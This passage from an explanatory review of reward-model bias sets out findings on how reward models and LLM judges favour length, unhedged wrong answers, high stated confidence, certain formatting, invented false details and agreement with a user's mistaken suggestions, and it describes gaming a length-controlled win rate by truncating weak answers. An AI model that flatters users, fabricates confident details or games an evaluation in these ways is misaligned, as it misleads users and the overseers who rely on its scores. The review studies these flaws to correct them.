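| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

DeBERTa did no better than chance when the two solutions were about equally long, so its 83.7% reflects length bias rather than mathematical ability. The newer models could usually tell right from wrong, but they did worse when the right solution was long. Fein and colleagues call this overcorrection and link it to the curated training data. Their explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause, because DeBERTa also differs from the other models in architecture and base model. The base model seems to matter, since the penalty varies even within the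 Skywork family.

Some of the drop could come from mistakes, which a reward model should penalize and which the small language model that wrote the verbose solutions may have added. But Fein and colleagues also removed the part of each reward model's internal signal that separates verbose solutions from concise ones (a later section explains how). AllenAI's accuracy on verbose solutions then rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, while its accuracy on concise ones hardly changed. Scattered mistakes would not explain this rise, although the removed signal may include other features of the small model's writing besides length.

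This penalty barely shows in correlations between length and score. In RewardBench 2, longer responses tend to score higher with all five models, and the rank correlation for AllenAI is 0.37. Among 64 sampled solutions to the same mathematics problem, the correlation for each of the four newer models is within 0.03 of zero. Perhaps few sampled solutions are nearly three times as long as the alternatives, as the rewritten ones were. If so, overcorrection would seldom affect best-of-N selection on problems like these, but could matter when one candidate contains far more explanation than the others.

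### A wrong answer between two right ones

DeBERTa and the newer models err in opposite directions, yet both rank texts transitively, and both respond to length when correctness is held fixed. The accuracy figures give a minimum for how often this changes the ranking of right and wrong. With AllenAI's model, the concise correct solution beat the incorrect one on 81.2% of problems, and the verbose one did so on 56.2%. On at least 25% of problems, therefore, the concise version won and the verbose version lost. The ranking on those problems, from top to bottom, was:

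1. concise correct solution
2. incorrect solution
3. verbose correct solution

This ranking contains no cycle, but it places the incorrect solution between two versions of the same correct one. For DeBERTa, the same subtraction shows that on at least 34% of problems the incorrect solution again ranked in the middle, below the verbose correct one and above the concise correct one. So neither model ranks solutions consistently by content.

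The direction of the error matters when testing or correcting a reward model. A test that checks only whether long responses win too often would miss the error in the newer models. The five changes in the table average to a drop of just 4.8 points, because DeBERTa's large gain offsets most of the losses. A length penalty in training might help a policy trained on DeBERTa's scores, but it would add to the penalty that AllenAI's model already applies.

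Few people want to read 477 words about a grade-school problem, so it is reasonable to rank the concise correct solution above the verbose correct one. But a preference for brevity doesn't justify ranking an incorrect solution above either.

### Length as a sign of information

Long responses often say more, so a reward model that favours them may be responding to what they say. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, make this argument for LLM judges. They propose that the quality a judge sees in a response is roughly the sum of two parts:

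- Desirability is the chance that the judge finds the response acceptable, given such things as its correctness, consistency and tone. It doesn't depend on length.
- Information mass is the amount of information in the response, which usually grows with length. They measure it by conditional entropy, or roughly how hard the text is to predict from the prompt.

To separate length from information, one study tripled the length of GPT-4's answers by repeating each one three times. A GPT-4 judge preferred the single copy more often than not, so it was clearly not judging by length alone. When GPT-4 was asked for detailed answers, those beat its ordinary answers 65.8% of the time, while concise answers won only 16.0% of the time.

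The two-part formula is harder to test than these results suggest. When a longer response loses, one can always attribute the loss to lower desirability, as Hu and colleagues do for the pasted answers, which they call less consistent. Another problem is that conditional entropy measures how surprising a text is rather than how useful it is. An invented "autumn hormone" is hard to predict, so it can raise the information mass of an answer about leaves.

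Ten reward models all gave their highest average score to GPT-4's detailed answers and their lowest to its concise ones. The answers differ in both length and information, so these results don't show which difference affected the scores.

Human raters in the same study chose the detailed answers over the ordinary ones 61.6% of the time. In the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, where the longer versions added only words, people usually chose the shorter version. The two studies used different questions and raters, but together they suggest that readers like extra information and dislike extra words.

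Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, trained a small neural network to predict a reward model's scores from response length alone. The predicted score rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases dipped slightly. One would expect this if the first hundred tokens usually add substance and later ones add less. But the curve combines responses to many prompts and doesn't hold content fixed, so it doesn't separate the effect of length from that of substance. The 100-token mark also comes from one dataset of dialogues and may not apply to essays or reports.

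### Evidence of quality and reasons for preference

Even if length has no value in itself, it can help predict which response people will prefer. In Zhao and colleagues' test data, annotators preferred the longer response in 58% of pairs. But the reward models in that study relied on length more than they needed to for predicting preferences. One built on Qwen2.5-7B agreed with the annotators on 80.7% of the pairs where they preferred the longer response, but on only 56.9% of those where they preferred the shorter one. After Zhao and colleagues trained it to be less sensitive to length, these figures were 73.6% and 65.7%, while its overall accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.8%.

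With the data for general questions, however, accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing, when Singhal and colleagues balanced the training data so that the longer response won no more often than the shorter one. On that dataset, the original reward model had apparently learned little besides length.

Length can be evidence of quality without being a reason to prefer a response. A thick guidebook probably covers more towns than a thin one, but a traveller who has read both can compare their coverage directly and no longer needs the page count. A reward model receives the whole text, so in principle it could also judge the content directly. When it can't do this well, length may still improve its scores, but relying on length also causes systematic errors on short good answers and long bad ones.

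Lamparth and colleagues formalize this distinction. They call an attribute spurious if the expected true quality of a response doesn't depend on it once the prompt and the other measured attributes are fixed. Whether length is spurious therefore depends on what else researchers measure. If they measure only tone and formatting, length will probably count as relevant, because longer responses often contain useful material that those measures miss. If they could also measure how much correct and useful information each response contains, length might count as spurious. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that their definition can classify length as relevant merely because it correlates with quality.

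### Length-controlled win rates

Chatbot rankings have the same problem when an LLM judge favours long answers. In the AlpacaEval test, a GPT-4 judge compares a chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, and the chatbot's score is how often it wins. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that instructions about length could easily change the result. The baseline model won only 22.9% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers when told to be as concise as possible, and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible.

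Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if the chatbot's answers were as long as the baseline's. They fit a formula to the judge's past verdicts:

P(chatbot wins) = σ(model term + length term + instruction term)

The model term represents the chatbot's overall quality relative to the baseline. The length term depends on the difference in length between the two answers and levels off when the difference is large. The instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others. To get the length-controlled win rate, the researchers set the length term to zero and average the resulting probabilities over all instructions.

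If the model term is −0.4, the length term is +0.8 and the instruction term is zero, the formula gives a win probability of σ(0.4), or about 60%. Without the length term, the probability is σ(−0.4), or about 40%, so the chatbot's apparent lead came entirely from its longer answer.

With this correction, the baseline model's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the instructions about length. The correction also raised the rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 chatbots. With so few chatbots, this improvement falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

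The method assumes that the goal is to compare answers as if they were equally long, which Dubois and colleagues call a simplification. It also fits one length effect per chatbot across all instructions, so a given difference in length counts the same in a tutorial as in an answer about the capital of France. Fein and colleagues therefore think that the method, like pooled corrections for reward models, may not carry over to best-of-N selection.

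The largest disagreement is whether the length correction also removes credit for information. Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to answer in three ways and compared each set of answers with its ordinary answers. The table shows how often each set won according to people, the GPT-4 judge, and the judge's verdicts after controlling for length.

| Answers requested | People | Judge | Judge, length-controlled |
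|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

The correction moved the judge's results away from the human raters' in every row. Hu and colleagues conclude that the correction is unreliable and propose instead comparing each answer with a reference answer of similar length. With this method, the judge and the human raters differed by about one percentage point on average.

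Dubois and colleagues want to use win rates to rank chatbots, so they think a chatbot shouldn't rise or fall much when someone tells it to be brief. Hu and colleagues see a detailed answer and a concise one as different products, and want a win rate to show which people prefer. The length correction suits the first purpose better than the second, so a length-controlled win rate is a poor guide to whether a particular long answer deserved to win.

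Someone could also exploit the correction by cutting a chatbot's weak answers to a few characters and leaving its best ones whole. The formula would then attribute the losses to the answers' shortness and predict many more wins at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues tried this with GPT-4's answers, the correction raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. A safeguard that limits how much the formula can attribute to length reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%.

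### When length is a reason

Many prompts have no single right length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) gives the example of a request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff, which a few sentences or several pages could satisfy. The setting often narrows the range, since someone listening to a voice assistant probably wants less than someone reading on a laptop. A reward model that receives only the prompt and the response may have no information about the setting.

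A length limit in the prompt can reverse which answer should win. Suppose annotators preferred a 200-word answer to an 80-word one. If the user had asked for at most 100 words, the shorter answer should win. Neither a fixed bonus nor a fixed penalty for length could rank the two answers correctly both with and without the limit. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* creates training data from such reversals by adding a limit between the lengths of the two answers. In its tests, an answer over the limit automatically loses, regardless of quality. GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit almost half the time.

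Without a stated limit, extra length is justified only by the correct and useful material it adds, such as a warning about a drug interaction. Because reading takes time, it is reasonable to prefer the shorter of two equally correct and complete answers, and sometimes to prefer a shorter answer that omits a minor detail. But someone who needs the solution to a mathematics problem is better served by a correct answer than by a wrong one that is 300 words shorter.

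## Confident tone, formatting and writing style

Adding a few words of doubt to a correct answer can lower its reward score more than adding 300 words of padding. Fein and colleagues tested their five reward models on questions from four test sets, covering school mathematics, academic subjects, general knowledge and a mix of reasoning tasks. Each answer had a direct version, such as "The answer is 12", and a hedged version, such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 12".

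### Flat and hedged answers

In Fein and colleagues' ranking, given earlier, every correct answer ranks above every wrong one, and hedging raises an answer's rank only when the answer is wrong. The table shows each model's results averaged over the four test sets.

| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer beats flat wrong answer | Hedged correct answer beats flat wrong answer | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged |
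|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 34% | 40% | 9.4 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 5% | 28% | 30.6 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 13% | 53% | 23.1 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 26% | 52% | 22.6 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 5% | 46% | 27.1 points |

A wrong answer is better for the reader if it comes with a warning, so the first column should be well above 50%. Instead, every model preferred the unhedged wrong answer. The only exception was on the general-knowledge test set, where AllenAI's model chose the hedged wrong answer 62.6% of the time.

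Hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6 points on average. DeBERTa's accuracy fell least, but it was close to chance even without the hedge. Skywork-Llama-8B, the benchmark leader, preferred an unhedged wrong answer to a hedged correct one more than half the time. On at least 27% of questions, the wrong answer again fell between two versions of the correct one in its ranking, below the unhedged version and above the hedged one.

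A fixed bonus for a flat tone can't produce that ranking, because it raises the scores of correct and wrong flat-toned answers equally. The reward model's score for tone has to depend on the factual knowledge encoded in the model.

These models' preference for unhedged answers hardly depended on whether they could answer the question. Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the unhedged version of the correct answer on 99.7% of the academic questions it could answer and 98.6% of those it got wrong. When Fein and colleagues removed the part of its internal signal that separates hedged from unhedged answers, those rates fell to 65.4% and 33.7%. The model apparently had some information about which questions it could answer, but its preference for unhedged answers was strong enough to hide it.

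### Stated confidence

A chatbot can also state its confidence as a number. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models favour responses with high confidence ratings. They took pairs of responses from RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, added an instruction asking for a confidence rating from 0 to 10, and appended random ratings to the responses.

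When two copies of the same response differed only in the rating, the reward models consistently preferred the copy with a rating of 7 to 10 over the copy with a rating of 0 to 3. This was true for both the better and the worse response in each original pair. When the better response had the low rating and the worse one had the high rating, the models picked the worse response much more often than they had without ratings.

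Leng and colleagues found that chatbots answering multiple-choice questions state higher confidence after RLHF, and they think this bias may explain why. But stated confidence doesn't always become less accurate after RLHF. When Llama3-8B answered directly, ordinary RLHF narrowed the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy on four of the six test sets, and the model's accuracy rose on all four.

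To fix this, they trained an existing reward model further on such copies, with the high rating winning for better responses and the low rating for worse ones. Afterwards the model scored worse responses higher when they carried a low confidence rating, and it ranked ordinary pairs about as well as before. But a "worse" response in preference data is one that lost a comparison, and it may still be true. If a dull correct answer lost to a lively correct one, this training would teach the model to favor low confidence in a true claim.

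Fein and colleagues used a similar test to see whether a reward model favours high confidence mainly on questions it can answer. They replaced the numbers with "low", "medium" and "high" because some models favoured particular numbers. For each question, they recorded whether the reward model gave the correct option its highest score and which confidence label it preferred on the correct answer. A rank correlation of 0 between the two means that the preferred label does not indicate whether the model scored the correct option highest.

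| Reward model | Correlation | After removing the confidence signal |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.035 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.146 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.386 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.102 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.129 |

Even the best original correlation is modest. The last column shows the results after removing the internal signals that go with each label. This helped both Qwen-based models and hurt both Llama-based ones, whose response to confidence labels seems to have carried real information along with the bias. Removing only half of the signal avoided the damage, raising AllenAI's correlation to 0.332 and leaving Skywork-Llama-8B's at 0.353. The test attaches labels only to correct answers, so it doesn't check whether a model would score a wrong answer higher when it is labeled with low confidence.

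An LLM judge would be a poor standard for detecting this bias. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that all the judges it tested, including GPT-4o, marked answers down for phrases expressing certainty or doubt, and more heavily for doubt.

### Bold text, lists and emoji

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested six formats. For each one, they paired 200 chatbot responses that used the format with copies that didn't, and had seven scorers choose between the two versions. FsfairX, the reward model that preferred the invented "autumn hormone", chose the version with bold text in 95.5% of pairs and the version with a list in 68.5%, but the version with emoji in only 15%. GPT-4 Turbo, acting as a judge, favoured all six formats, in 76% to 90% of pairs.

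Correcting one bias can leave another in place or make it worse. Other researchers retrained FsfairX on data designed to remove several biases, but not format biases. The retrained model chose bold text less often than the original did (77.5% of pairs) but lists more often (84%).

A few examples are enough to create such a preference. Zhang and colleagues deleted every pair containing lists from a preference dataset, and a reward model trained on the rest chose lists 51% of the time. When they added pairs in which the list always won, making up 0.7% of the dataset, the figure rose to 77.5%. The same amount of data for bold text raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%. The dataset had no other pairs with these formats to contradict the added ones. In ordinary data, where lists sometimes lose, a small number of biased pairs would probably have less effect.

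Wang and colleagues measured how much each format changes the score given by the reward model listed as Skywork-Llama-8B in the tables above. They had language models rewrite responses to a broad mixture of 512 prompts, and to 64 prompts asking how to do an everyday task. The table gives the average change in score from adding each feature.

| Feature added | Broad mixture | How-to questions |
|---|---|---|
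| Bold text | +0.39 | +1.04 |
| List | +0.02 | +2.30 |
| Italics | −0.60 | −0.74 |
| Affirmative opening, such as "Sure" | −0.48 | −0.86 |
| Link | −0.84 | −0.10 |
| Exclamation marks | −1.02 | −0.64 |
| Emoji | −2.20 | −1.48 |

The largest effect on the broad mixture is a penalty for emoji. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 2.20 points gives the higher-scoring response a 90% chance of winning, so emoji put a response at a serious disadvantage against an otherwise equal one. Lists have a near-zero average effect, which may combine gains on some prompts, such as how-to questions, with losses on others.

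These effects matter most when responses are close in quality. On RewardBench 2, the three Skywork models that Fein and colleagues tested scored the preferred response an average of 3.65 to 20.22 points above the rejected ones, depending on the model. A list would seldom overturn a gap of 20 points. But in best-of-N selection, all the candidates come from one language model and many are about equally good, so a 2-point bonus could often decide which one is selected.

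### Triple spaces

The strangest preference that Wang and colleagues' automated search turned up was for three spaces between words instead of one. On questions about politics, the triple-spaced version of a response scored more than a point higher on average, though the LLM judge preferred it in only about 2% of pairs. They then tested the attribute on all 20 of their topics. Some of the results were:

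| Topic | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Asking for agreement with a conspiracy theory | +2.37 |
| Asking whether the model is conscious | +2.31 |
| Medical advice | +1.09 |
| How-to guides | +0.25 |
| High-school mathematics | −1.42 |
| Python debugging | −2.20 |
| Short scientific explanations | −2.34 |
| Workplace emails | −3.68 |

The effect was positive on 13 topics and negative on seven. The average over all 20 was about +0.07, so anyone who pooled the topics would have concluded that spacing did not affect the reward model's scores.

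Nobody has explained why the model behaves this way. The topics with a bonus mostly call for conversation, and those with a penalty mostly call for a finished piece of text or code, but there are exceptions. For example, medical advice received a bonus, while dream interpretation received a small penalty. Wang and colleagues suggest that researchers who study the internal workings of reward models investigate triple spacing.

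### Invented details

The same search covered questions about events that sound plausible but never happened. One prompt asked whether a newspaper had corrected a poll on its website but not in print. The original response said it couldn't provide information about specific articles. The rewritten version added that the editor-in-chief, "Jane Doe", had said, "That's false." Adding a made-up quotation like this raised the score by an average of 1.10 to 1.29 points, depending on which language model rewrote the response.

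Wang and colleagues suspected that the quotation was one case of a broader preference. They told the rewriters to add specific false details about the imaginary event that were not obviously wrong, without changing whether the response refused or complied. These details raised the score by 2.52 points on average, but the LLM judge preferred the version with them in only 16% of pairs.

The result fits the findings on hedging, since a precise detail, like a flat tone, makes a writer sound informed. But the responses also differ in content, because the rewritten one makes false claims that the original doesn't. A reward model that treated all formats and tones equally could therefore still have this fault. To avoid it, the model would need to detect that it has no evidence for the claim, which is difficult when the event sounds real.

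On questions about consciousness, a chatbot's false claim to "continuously learn" from conversations raised the score by 0.57 to 0.95 points, but the judge preferred the response with the claim in about 12% of pairs.

### Whose style the score favours

Language models have recognizable habits of phrasing, and a reward model might favour some models' habits over others'. Fein and colleagues tested this with 4,800 responses to real users' prompts, written by 24 language models. They measured how typical each response was of a given model in three steps:

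1. They calculated how probable the response was according to that model, adjusted for the size of the text.
2. They calculated the same figure for nine other language models and took the median.
3. They subtracted the median from the first figure. This prevents a response from counting as typical of one model merely because every model finds it predictable.

They repeated this for ten language models and correlated the results with the scores from each reward model. The average absolute correlation for each reward model was between 0.08 and 0.12, though some correlations with single language models were between 0.2 and 0.4. Squaring the correlations gives a rough estimate of the share of variation in score rankings associated with style, which is about 1% on average and 4% to 16% in the strongest cases.

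All five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B, including those built from other companies' models. They did not all favour the language models they were built from. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, built from Qwen3-0.6B, had a correlation of −0.05 with that model's style and +0.37 with the style of Qwen2.5-7B.

Fein and colleagues conclude that model-specific style contaminates the scores, but part of the correlation may instead reflect quality. Qwen2.5-7B is a stronger model than several of the others, so text to which it assigns a higher probability than they do may be better. All four newer reward models gave lower or nearly unchanged scores to text typical of the old Llama 2 models, which also fits this explanation. The correlations also pool responses to different prompts, so they have the same problem as the pooled length correlations discussed earlier. A stronger test would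 compare scores for the same content rewritten in the phrasing of different models.

### What reward models memorize

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked at where such preferences might come from. They trained the same small reward model 25 times on different subsets of a preference dataset. Each pair of responses was in the training data for 20 of these runs and absent from the other five. Their measure of memorization is:

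chance of ranking the pair correctly after training on it − chance of ranking it correctly without having seen it

If the model ranks a pair correctly 95% of the time after training on it and 55% of the time otherwise, the score is 0.40. A high score means the model couldn't infer the ranking from other examples and had to memorize it.

In PRISM, a dataset with responses from 21 language models, the identity of the model that wrote a response was among the strongest predictors of these results. The reward model never received the models' names, so it must have picked up on differences in the responses. As a shortcut, it learned to favor the models that usually win, which people's votes also favored. When one of those models lost a comparison, the reward model often got the result wrong unless it had memorized that pair from its training data.

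The second dataset, Community, contained a different shortcut. All the responses to a prompt came from one language model, so the reward model couldn't use model identity to choose between them. It did much worse on unseen comparisons by people with at most a secondary education. These people wrote about the same topics as the others, in similar English, but nearly all of them had joined in a second round of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward model was memorizing traits of that group.

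The reward model also memorized pairs in which people strongly preferred one response, probably because widening the score gap on such pairs is a safe way to reduce the training loss. Ideally, it would have learned general rules for these easy comparisons and memorized the difficult exceptions. On unseen pairs, it relied too much on length and on whether the response complied with the request. It learned from other examples to favour compliance, but had to memorize the cases in which people preferred a refusal.

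These are associations between features of the data and the model's accuracy, and Verhoeven and colleagues don't claim they are causal. Most experiments used a base model with only about a billion parameters, though a smaller set of runs with a larger model led to the same conclusions. The estimates for individual pairs are also rough, because each comes from five held-out runs.

### Which of these can justify a preference

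Confidence can justify a preference, but the right preference depends on how likely the answer is to be wrong and how much an error would cost. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) turns this into a training reward: 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. If the model is right with probability p, answering earns p − λ(1 − p) on average, so it should decline to answer when:

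p < λ / (1 + λ)

The threshold is 50% for homework help with λ = 1 and about 99% for a medical diagnosis with λ = 100. The model should always answer only when errors carry no penalty (λ = 0).

Hedging is less drastic than declining to answer, but the same reasoning applies. If a hedge takes 1 point from a correct answer and adds 3 to a wrong one, hedging raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is below 75%. Under the ranking that Fein and colleagues use, an honest writer who hedges loses a little on answers that turn out to be right but gains on those that turn out to be wrong, which answers the objection that the ranking punishes honest hedging. If a reward model usually lowers the score for hedging whether the answer is right or wrong, there may be no level of doubt at which hedging raises the expected score.

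Lists and bold text can help a reader find the next step or the main point, so a larger bonus for lists on how-to questions is reasonable in principle. Checking whether 2.30 points is the right amount would require readers' votes on the same pairs. The human votes that Zhang and colleagues examined showed no general preference for emoji, but that isn't evidence of a dislike strong enough to justify the 2.20-point penalty for them. A user who asks for a cheerful party invitation may well want emoji.

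Triple spacing is the clearest case of an attribute that doesn't deserve a bonus, since it leaves the words unchanged and makes the text harder to read. A penalty is defensible, so the reward model is at fault for favoring triple spacing in answers to political questions, but not for penalizing it in workplace emails. Invented details should count against an answer to a factual question, however well they read, but they are wanted in a short story, so no single bonus or penalty would suit both requests.

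The same text is equally useful whichever model wrote it, so authorship gives readers no reason to prefer it. At best, a familiar style is evidence that the content is good. That evidence weakens once a less accurate model learns to write in the same style, and the reward model would then credit that model with accuracy it lacks.

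## User opinions and the wording of the prompt

A reward model reads the prompt as well as the response, so the same response can get a different score when the user adds an opinion to the question or rewords it. Scores for different prompts aren't comparable, and best-of-N selection only compares responses to one prompt, so a higher score under the new prompt means little by itself. The useful test is to score the same responses under both prompts and see whether their order changes.

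### One question, two rankings

Suppose a reward model scores three answers to the question "What is the capital of Australia?", with and without an opinion from the user.

| Answer | Plain question | With "I think it's Sydney" |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 4 | 7 |
| Sydney | 2 | 8 |
| Melbourne | 1 | 5 |

The user's opinion raises the score of the correct answer by 3 points and that of the wrong answer, "Sydney", by 6, so "Sydney" now scores higher. Each column still gives a transitive ranking. The two rankings conflict only if the prompts pose the same choice. In that case, the flip is a framing effect and violates invariance.

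The effect of the prompt on a pair of responses A and B is the change in the gap between them:

[r(x′, A) − r(x′, B)] − [r(x, A) − r(x, B)]

Here x is the original prompt and x′ the altered one. Each prompt's arbitrary constant cancels in the gap between two answers' scores. For Canberra and Sydney, the gap goes from +2 to −1, a change of −3. For Canberra and Melbourne, it goes from +3 to +2, which doesn't change the order. A pair flips only if the change is larger than the original gap and in the opposite direction, so pairs with small gaps flip most easily.

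These flips make a money pump possible, which could not happen if the prompt stayed fixed. Suppose a program holds the answer "Canberra" and gives up 0.5 points for any swap that raises its score by more than 0.5. A trader adds the user's opinion to the prompt and trades the program "Sydney" for "Canberra", then deletes the opinion and trades "Canberra" back. The program loses 1 point per round, and this can repeat indefinitely, even though the program follows a transitive ranking at every step.

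### Agreement in human preferences

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) is the starting point for much of the research on sycophancy in reward models. It showed that five AI assistants adjusted their answers to suit the user. The assistants praised a poem or an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When the user suggested a wrong answer and added "but I'm really not sure", accuracy fell by up to 27%.

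Developers had trained all five assistants on human feedback, so the researchers looked for the cause in Anthropic's public preference data. GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs of responses on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a statistical model used the results to predict which response people had picked. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, though not always the best. More truthful responses were also more likely to be picked. No single feature changed a response's chance of being picked by more than about 6%.

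Sharma and colleagues also added a dialogue to the prompt of the reward model used in training Claude 2, an Anthropic model. In the dialogue, the user explicitly asks for truthful responses. Best-of-N selection with this prompt gave more truthful responses than selection with the ordinary one. The reward model evidently had information about which responses were true, but how much that information affected its ranking depended on the prompt.

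Their analysis of the preference data doesn't separate agreement with true beliefs from agreement with false ones. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, count agreement as sycophancy only when the user's claim calls for correction or qualification. They had a language model give each claim a label such as valid, invalid or contested, then place each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. On 299 examples, the model's judgments matched those of a human majority 92% of the time.

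The table shows how much more often the preferred response was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

| Preference data | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's data | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In Anthropic's data, which Sharma and colleagues also used, people favoured agreement much more when a factual claim was valid than when a moral claim was invalid. Chatbot Arena shows the opposite pattern. Its voters are members of the public who compare chatbots for themselves, whereas Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values. The preference for agreement seems to depend a good deal on who votes and what they vote on.

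When most users in the training data are right, the data reward agreement for good reason. But a reward model can then learn to favor agreement in general, even with users who are wrong.

Instructions to an LLM judge can have a similar effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote grading instructions based on values such as empathy and supportiveness, then trained a small language model on the judge's grades. Training with instructions that stressed a value produced about 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than training with instructions that played it down. The researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to favour sycophancy. Stressing values picked at random increased such agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

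### Wrong suggestions from users

Fein and colleagues tested directly for ranking flips in their five reward models. They used only questions on which a model scored the correct option highest without a suggested answer, then added "I think the answer is …" to the prompt. The table shows how often each model preferred the user's suggested answer.

| Reward model | User suggests a wrong answer | User suggests the correct answer |
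|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |

Ideally, the middle column would be 0% and the last column 100%. Instead, a wrong suggestion led the models to favour the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. The rate also varied by subject. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the benchmark leader, it was 11.7% on general knowledge and 51.0% on school mathematics.

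Some flips have causes other than a preference for agreement. DeBERTa had ranked the correct answer first on all of these questions, but when the user endorsed that answer, it ranked another one first about 40% of the time. Its rankings seem to be unstable under almost any change to the prompt. AllenAI's model is a clearer case of sycophancy, because it almost never dropped a correct answer that the user endorsed but switched to the user's wrong answer more than half the time.

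### Why removing agreement removes too much

Fein and colleagues then tried to remove the preference for agreement from the models. A reward model represents each prompt and response as a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in space. The researchers found the direction that separates responses agreeing with the user from those disagreeing, and removed the component along that direction before the model computed its score. The next section describes the general method, which worked fairly well for length and hedging.

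The deletion did not work well for agreement. On mathematics questions that AllenAI's model got wrong unaided, a correct suggestion from the user led it to the right answer 96.3% of the time before the deletion and 27.6% after, about the rate expected from guessing among four options. On mathematics questions that it got right unaided, the rate at which it followed wrong suggestions rose from 75.6% to 88.7%. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, on a mixed set of reasoning tasks, that rate fell from 36.5% to 16.0%, but correct suggestions also helped much less often, in 16.8% of cases instead of 57.0%.

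A response that agrees with the user repeats the user's answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. The same direction represents this repetition in both cases, so deleting it removes both kinds of agreement. To penalize only agreement with wrong answers, the scorer would have to combine information about whether the response agrees and whether the answer is correct.

Fein and colleagues checked whether another direction could separate the two kinds. They trained a simple classifier on the models' internal signals and measured how often it ranked a random example of one kind above a random example of the other. It did so 49% to 77% of the time across the five models, where 50% is chance. Similar classifiers for length and hedging were almost perfect in some models.

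Some reported successes against sycophancy concern a simpler problem. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) added the opening "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the winning responses in their training data and 20% of the losing ones. An ordinary reward model trained on these data was 11.4 points less accurate on altered test pairs than one trained on the original data, while their method lost only 1.7 points. They call this sycophantic bias, but the phrase is the same whatever the user believes. The problem is simpler because a reward model can ignore a stock phrase without losing useful information, while whether a response agrees with the user can sometimes help show which answer is right.

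### Sycophancy despite instructions against it

Developers might hope to avoid the problem by writing down that sycophancy is bad. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, tested this using Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a public document that describes how the model should behave and discourages sycophancy. They turned it into 329 separate criteria, such as whether a response overstates its certainty, and used 89 of them in their experiments. Three open language models scored responses on each criterion and also ranked the responses with the constitution as a guide. The researchers then looked for the weights that best predicted the rankings:

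reward = weight₁ × score₁ + weight₂ × score₂ + …

The weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma 3 12B, near zero for Qwen3 14B and negative for GPT-OSS 20B. With Gemma, when two responses scored the same on everything else, the more sycophantic one therefore tended to rank higher, despite the constitution. The weight may partly reflect some quality that the other criteria miss, such as warmth.

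Praise for a poem may be sincere, so a response can't be scored for sycophancy on its text alone. The grader compared the response with new responses to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed. If the new responses lacked the praise, the original counted as sycophantic. An ordinary reward model can't make this comparison because it is given only one prompt and one response.

Because the weight was explicit, the researchers could change it. They used the altered reward to pick the best response to each prompt and trained the language models on those responses. They then had each model rate the same text from 1 to 5, once after the user claimed to like it and once after the user claimed to dislike it. The average difference between the ratings shrank substantially in all three models as the penalty on sycophancy grew. It also shrank for arguments, although the training had covered only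 poems and mathematical solutions. Some difference remained even with large penalties, partly because the sycophancy scores contained errors.

This penalty is more selective than deleting a direction, because it spares agreement that doesn't depend on the user's opinion. But it would also penalize a response that changed because the opinion was good evidence. That matters little for ratings of a mathematical solution, since a solution isn't correct just because the user likes it. It would matter for questions where the user has knowledge the model lacks, and Gaebler and colleagues didn't test such questions.

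### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

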